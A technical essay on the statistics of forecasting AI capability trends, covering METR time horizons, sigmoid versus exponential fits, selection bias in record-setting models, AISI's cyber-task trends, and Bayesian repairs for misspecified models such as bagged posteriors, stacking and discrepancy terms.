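The Bayesian re-analysis that separated typical from marginal horizons also tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: linear, quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. On the new suite's data, the four shapes' cross-validated predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points and their squared errors were nearly identical, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others all reach it eventually.

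METR staff replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of these shapes probably wouldn't fit the early years. They guessed that the linear shape and a power law slightly steeper than linear would fit best. When the statistician added the older models and refitted, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The close scores don't show that all four shapes fit well, because the older models put a visible kink in the series that every smooth curve fit poorly. The re-analysis didn't try a broken line.

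The near-tie may also reflect how the test works. Each AI model in the analysis has its own ability, which can lie above or below the trend. If the cross-validation leaves out single task results, as it seems to, the model's other results still determine its ability, and the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out whole models, or everything after a certain date, would be a much harder test of the trajectories.

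Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of a series, predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), some form of acceleration predicted better than a straight line from 2023 onward. The best predictor across the three was a pair of lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

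A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML. The series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily miss a break. The models also get just five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers have had little reason to train for.

If reasoning and non-reasoning models each follow their own steady line, as in the two-line result, the record speeds up when reasoning models take the lead, even though neither line bends. But in the LessWrong fit, the faster trend starts before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several non-reasoning models lie on it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split between the two kinds of model isn't clean and that several other accelerating curves predict nearly as well. It concludes that progress sped up but the growth rate is still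 uncertain, which is about as much as these data can support.

### A sigmoid with its fastest growth in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models. A sigmoid grows exponentially at first, rises fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, and then levels off. The paper puts the inflection at 6 June 2025 and argues that a plateau is about as plausible as continued exponential growth.

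Their sigmoid fit minimises squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises squared errors in log minutes. The choice matters a lot because the horizons range from a few seconds to nearly three hours. In minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% adds about 1,000 to the sum of squares, while overestimating GPT-2's horizon tenfold adds about 0.1. The sigmoid therefore follows the last few models, and the first five years of data have almost no effect on it.

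The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR didn't fit its curve to minimize that error. Such numbers mean little when models are fitted to different criteria. In the same comparison, a more flexible exponential model scores 2,875, even though it includes METR's curve as a special case, because it too was fitted to a different criterion. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

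Later measurements have already contradicted the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons around the inflection in June 2025 were 90 to 110 minutes in the paper's data, which puts the ceiling between three and four hours. METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite before the paper came out, and Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours.

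Their second model multiplies one sigmoid for an AI model's basic abilities by another for its reasoning, with the reasoning sigmoid's inflection at June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. This makes it harder to test, because by then the horizons were at or past the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. The algebra supports the second reason. If $x$ is the exponential continuation of early growth and $\gamma$ is the ceiling, the sigmoid equals $x/(1 + x/\gamma)$. When $x$ is a tenth of the ceiling, the two curves differ by only 9%. The existing data can rule out a ceiling near today's horizons, but the effect of one ten times higher would not yet be visible, so the lack of a slowdown is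 weak evidence about when one will start.

### Errors carried over from the success curve

METR's bootstrap also refits the trend line to every resample, so the trend's uncertainty includes the uncertainty in the horizons. An ordinary regression on the published horizons leaves out that uncertainty, because it treats the horizons as exact and estimates their noise from the scatter around the line.

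Uncertainty in individual time horizons can make the estimated doubling time imprecise. The intervals for GPT-4 (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) each correspond to a standard error of about 0.54 doublings. If the errors were independent, the 6.5 doublings between the two models would have a standard error of 0.76. The doubling time of 151 days would then have a 95% interval of 123 to 196 days.

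The errors in the horizon estimates aren't independent, since all models attempt the same tasks. According to METR, this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. An error shared by every horizon would shift the whole line without changing its slope. But different tasks determine a three-minute horizon and a five-hour one, so errors are shared mostly among models of similar strength, which tend to be released around the same time. A few unusually easy two-hour tasks could raise the horizons of every model released within half a year. That would look like a burst of progress on the chart, and a break test that assumes independent residuals would be too likely to detect a break. Repeating the break search on each bootstrap resample of the tasks would show how often the result depends on a few tasks.

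The flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes probably doesn't explain the acceleration in METR's chart. It could bend the trend, because horizons rise quickly across it even if ability grows steadily, and the leading models crossed most of it in 2024. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability directly, after rescaling, it almost coincided with the horizons from a logistic curve with a common slope. The chart therefore tracks ability fairly well, including its faster rise. The problem is more serious for longer tasks, where, as they note, difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or steeply with human time and a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it.

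### Records are a selected sample

Both METR and Epoch usually fit only the models that set a record. A model is more likely to set one if its measured score happens to be too high, so records overstate the frontier. The bias grows with the number of contenders. If several equally good models have independent errors of 0.3 doublings, the highest score of two will be too high by 0.17 doublings on average, and the highest of five by 0.35. If the number of contenders per round rose from one to five over two years, selection alone would add about 0.17 doublings a year to the trend, which is small compared with the 2.8 a year in METR's trend since 2023.

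Selection also affects the break tests by inflating $F$. A running record can never fall, and it leaves out the weaker models that would show the true scatter, so the points look smoother than independent measurements would.

The record also depends on which models are tested. METR warns that its list of the most capable models is incomplete, and its May 2026 update had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Epoch's April study prepared the data in four ways, one of which included all the main numbered releases from three developers, whether or not they set a record. Its broad conclusions held under all four, so the acceleration since 2023 is unlikely to result solely from using record-setting models.

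### AISI's trend and the models that beat it

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, shows how quickly a fitted doubling time can go out of date. AISI tests models on finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and estimates the length of task that they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

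AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows whether a single model drives the slope. Like a bootstrap, it can't show that the fitted curve has the wrong shape, and it can make an estimate look more precise than it is. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, also found that its doubling time was robust to leaving out any one model. Yet when it added tasks with several rounds of interaction, the estimate was 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612.

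For new models, the better comparison is a prediction interval. If a line fitted to $n$ points has residual standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction error for one new model at date $t_*$ has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_* - \bar t)^2}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}\right]$$

Suppose eight models, evenly spaced over 15 months, scatter around the line by 0.3 doublings. For a model released ten weeks later, the 95% prediction interval extends 0.94 doublings either way, so a horizon above the line would have to be nearly twice the predicted value to count as evidence against the fit. Over those ten weeks, trends with doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months diverge by only about 14%. A single release soon after the fit can therefore reveal a large jump, but it can't distinguish between two such growth rates.

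It is also hard to measure how far the two new models exceeded the trend, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate horizons.

AISI leaves open whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Refitting the line to include them would shorten the estimated doubling time in either case. A more informative test would keep the February line fixed and compare the next several models with it, using tasks long enough for them to fail.

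## Forecasting when every candidate model is wrong

AISI's fitted trends went out of date within months, and on other series, several curves give similar values for the past but different forecasts for next year. Probably none of them is right, but someone may still need a forecast. Bayesian methods are appealing here because they assign probabilities to parameters and even to models, but those probabilities can be misleading when every model is wrong.

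### What a posterior describes

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior $\pi(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{\int \pi(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)\,d\theta}$$

If no parameter value is true, it isn't obvious what a posterior probability is a probability of. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews one answer. Among all distributions $q$ over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimises

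$$E_q\big[-\log p(y \mid \theta)\big] + KL(q, \pi)$$

The posterior balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior, whether or not the model is right. As data accumulate, fitting the data dominates.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. Usually this set contains only the pseudo-true parameter. If it contains more than one point, the posterior may never settle on a limiting distribution.

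Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, in large samples, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance $A^{-1}/n$. But the estimate varies between samples with the sandwich covariance, $A^{-1}BA^{-1}/n$. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, therefore has the right centre but generally the wrong width. Its coverage can be close to 0 if the model badly understates the noise, or close to 1 if it badly overstates it.

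A simple repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, which widens the posterior. For a single parameter, $w = A/B$ gives the right width. With several parameters, one power usually can't correct them all. In the earlier example of five compute levels, where the noise is three times as large at the highest level and the model uses the average noise variance, the right $w$ is 0.62 for the exponent and 1 for the average log loss.

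An analyst can also replace the log-likelihood with another criterion, such as the Huber loss, but the scale of that criterion then determines the width of the posterior. For example, averaging the Huber loss over 240 runs instead of summing it would make the intervals about 15 times as wide if the data dominate the prior.

### Bagging the posterior

Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, recommend a repair that doesn't require the analyst to calculate a sandwich. Draw $M$ observations with replacement from the $N$ in the data, compute the ordinary posterior, repeat this about 100 times, and average the posteriors. The variance of the result is the sum of two parts:

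$$\text{average posterior variance} \;+\; \text{variance of the posterior means across resamples}$$

The first part is the model's reported uncertainty. The second is the bootstrap's estimate of how much the answer would change with new data, which doesn't rely on the model's noise assumption.

In their illustration, a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for 100 observations whose true standard deviation is 5. With $M = N$ and a weak prior, the bagged variance is about $1/100 + 25/100 = 0.26$. The table gives the consequences, calculated for normal data.

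| | Standard posterior | Bagged posterior | Correct sampling spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for the mean | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a 95% interval contains the true mean | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that intervals from two independent data sets overlap | 42% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The last row is a check that doesn't require deciding what the true parameter is. If two independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the same quantity, they should overlap at least $0.95^2 \approx 90\%$ of the time, because they must overlap whenever both contain it. The standard posterior fails this check badly, so two teams with equally good data could publish contradictory results.

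When the model is right, the two parts of the variance are equal, and bagging with $M = N$ makes intervals $\sqrt{2}$ times too wide. Setting $M = 2N$ corrects this. More generally, *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting covariance as $(A^{-1} + A^{-1}BA^{-1})/n$ divided by $M/N$. For one parameter, the width is therefore right when $M/N = 1 + A/B$. An analyst who doesn't know $A/B$ can keep $M = N$ and accept intervals that are somewhat too wide.

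Bagging does not change where a model's forecast is centred, so in the running example, the forecast from a bagged power law without a floor would still be centred on the wrong value.

### How averaging picks one wrong model

Bayesian model averaging takes a weighted average of several models' forecasts. Each model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior for that model's parameters. This works well if one of the models is true. If none is, the weight goes to the model closest to the truth in KL divergence, even if it is only slightly closer than the others.

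Suppose one wrong model is closer than another by 0.05 nats per observation (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). After 200 observations, the expected gap is $200 \times 0.05 = 10$ nats, and the odds are

$$e^{10} \approx 22{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

These odds are relative to the other wrong model, so they are not evidence about whether the favoured model is right. A lead of 0.05 nats is also tiny. If the noise is normal and of known size, a curve that misses every run by 1.00 noise standard deviations has that lead over one that misses every run by 1.05.

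The favoured model may not even be the one closer to the truth. If the log-likelihood ratio varies between observations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total over 200 observations has a standard deviation of about 7. The worse model then fits better in 8% of data sets and gets a weight above 90% in 4% of them. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proves that if two models are equally wrong, one of them ends up with a probability near 1, and each is equally likely to be that one. Averaging the model probabilities over resampled data sets makes such confident mistakes rarer. If each resample has as many observations as the original data set ($M = N$), the 4% falls to about 0.3%. For choosing between models, Huggins and Miller suggest smaller resamples, with a default of $M = N^{0.95}$, or about 150 observations out of 200.

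The weights also depend on choices that hardly affect each model's fit. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1. Widening the scale of its prior from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about 100. Listing the same model twice doubles its weight. An analyst who includes four near-copies of a power law and one rival therefore favours the power law before seeing any data.

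### Stacking and its blind spot

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts observations left out of the fit. Yao and colleagues maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. In their simplest example, the truth is a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates have means 1 to 8 and the same variance. Model averaging converges on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking gives that candidate about 60% and the one with mean 4 about 40%, which comes closer to the truth than either alone. Listing a candidate twice doesn't change the combined forecast.

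In simulated regressions where every candidate model was wrong, Yao and colleagues found that stacking predicted better than model averaging or choosing a single model. Stacking was unstable with very small samples, and the leave-one-out scores it relies on were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. The Chinchilla formula has six parameters, including the noise level, so it needs at least 30 runs by that standard.

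The bigger problem for forecasting is that the left-out observations lie within the sampled range, while the forecast lies outside it. Stacking's large-sample guarantee applies to new observations from the same distribution as the old ones, and a run with 100 times the compute doesn't come from that distribution. For example, leaving out runs from the sampled range can hardly distinguish between the earlier near-optimal fits with exponents of 0.08 and 0.22, although their forecasts differ widely.

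Stacking also can't forecast a value outside the range of its candidates' forecasts. The example of Vuong's test compared two wrong models, the power law without a floor and the log-linear curve. The power law's maximised likelihood is typically about 440 times higher, so model averaging gives it nearly all the weight, and stacking does too. But no weighted average of the two models' forecasts, 1.72 and 1.62, can reach the true loss of 1.95.

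Choosing the weights by how well the models predict larger or later runs would be a more relevant test. There are usually only a few such runs, so the weights would be imprecise, and the forecast would still extrapolate beyond all of those runs. Where feasible, Yao and colleagues prefer to fit one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, as the coupled scaling law contains the additive one.

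### What an analyst can still claim

The safest choice is to make no claim beyond the sampled range. A statement such as "The loss fell from 3.00 to 2.40 over a hundredfold increase in compute" stays true whatever the result of the next run. Reporting the total fall instead of an exponent also makes it harder for a reader to extrapolate by accident. But this doesn't help a developer decide whether to pay for a larger run.

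Forecasting over a shorter range can reduce the error while keeping some of the forecast's usefulness. A power law drawn through the losses at $C = 1$ and $C = 100$ predicts 1.92 at $C = 10{,}000$, where the true loss is 2.10. If the developer first trains a model at $C = 1{,}000$ and redraws the power law through the losses at $C = 100$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the prediction is 2.06. The intermediate run uses a tenth of the final run's compute, which is worth spending if the forecast might lead the developer to cancel the final run. For calendar trends, forecasters can get intermediate data just by waiting, but a government planning two years ahead can't wait.

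A third option is to report several named forms with their separate forecasts. In the running example, an analyst with runs up to $C = 10{,}000$ could report typical forecasts of 1.62 for the log-linear curve, 1.72 for the power law and 1.95 for the power law with a floor. Readers can then see which assumption the forecast depends on, and if all three forecasts lead to the same decision, nobody has to choose between them. Jewson notes that different models often lack equivalent parameters, so it makes more sense to compare their predictions than their exponents. The weakness is that the list includes only forms the analyst thought of. Without the third form, the other two forecasts would look reassuringly close. A list should therefore include at least one form that flattens and one that doesn't, and its range shouldn't be presented as a confidence interval.

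A flexible regression, such as a spline or the small neural network that Barkeshli and colleagues used, may be the best tool for questions about the sampled range. But it needs more data than a formula with five parameters, and beyond that range its forecast depends mainly on how the analyst built it. Jewson also warns that even very complex models can be misspecified.

The last option is to keep the formula and add an explicit term for its error. Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced this idea in 2001, and the lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) write it, for a straight line through the origin, as

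$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise and $\delta$ is the model discrepancy, the gap between the line and the true curve. The analyst gives $\delta$ a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, a distribution over curves in which values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated and values at distant inputs are nearly independent.

In a 2014 paper, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used a simple example in which ignoring the discrepancy between the model and reality gave biased and overconfident estimates. Including a term for the discrepancy made the predictions correct within the range of the data, but it recovered the true parameter only when the prior for the discrepancy was realistic. The data alone can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy, because a steeper line with a downward-sloping discrepancy can predict the same values as a flatter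 line without one.

*Model Discrepancy*, a set of university lecture slides, calls Gaussian process discrepancy models inaccurate for extrapolation, and the running example shows why. The power law misses the five noiseless losses by about 2%, so the analyst might give $\delta$ a standard deviation of 2%. Far from the data, $\delta$ returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. At a million times the smallest compute, the 95% interval of roughly 1.65 to 1.79 still excludes 1.95.

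A discrepancy that grows with distance does better here. The exponents between neighbouring runs fall from 0.054 to 0.025, changing by about 0.01 with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the analyst starts from the last exponent and lets it drift by random steps of that size. After two more tenfold increases, the log of the loss has a standard deviation of

$$\log 10 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.05$$

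because the first step affects both tenfold increases and the second affects only one. The forecast is 1.87, with a 95% interval of 1.69 to 2.07, which includes the true loss. But the step size comes from only three changes, all in the same direction, and the random walk treats that direction as chance. The width of the interval is largely the analyst's judgement, and the report should say so.

A short-range forecast from two or three named functional forms is probably the best of these options for decisions about the next training run or the next six months. A growing discrepancy term is more useful when someone needs a single interval for a longer extrapolation.

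### A specimen report

The following report covers the refit of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu and colleagues, using results described in earlier sections.

Besiroglu and colleagues fitted $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ to 240 training runs reconstructed from a published plot, minimising the Huber loss of the log-residuals. For the formula of this type closest to those runs, they estimated that the best model size grows with compute with an exponent $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of 0.513 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.55). The optimiser came very close to the minimum, three ways of counting the weights gave similar parameters, and two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. However, restoring five excluded runs raises the exponent to 0.57, so the fit is sensitive to the choice of runs. A law with an interaction between size and data predicts the longest runs slightly better but the largest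 models slightly worse. The interval covers only sampling variation, not the choice of runs, errors in the formula, or changes in text or training recipe at larger scales. Sampling variation alone leaves a range of 4 to 40 tokens per weight for the best ratio at $10^{26}$ operations.
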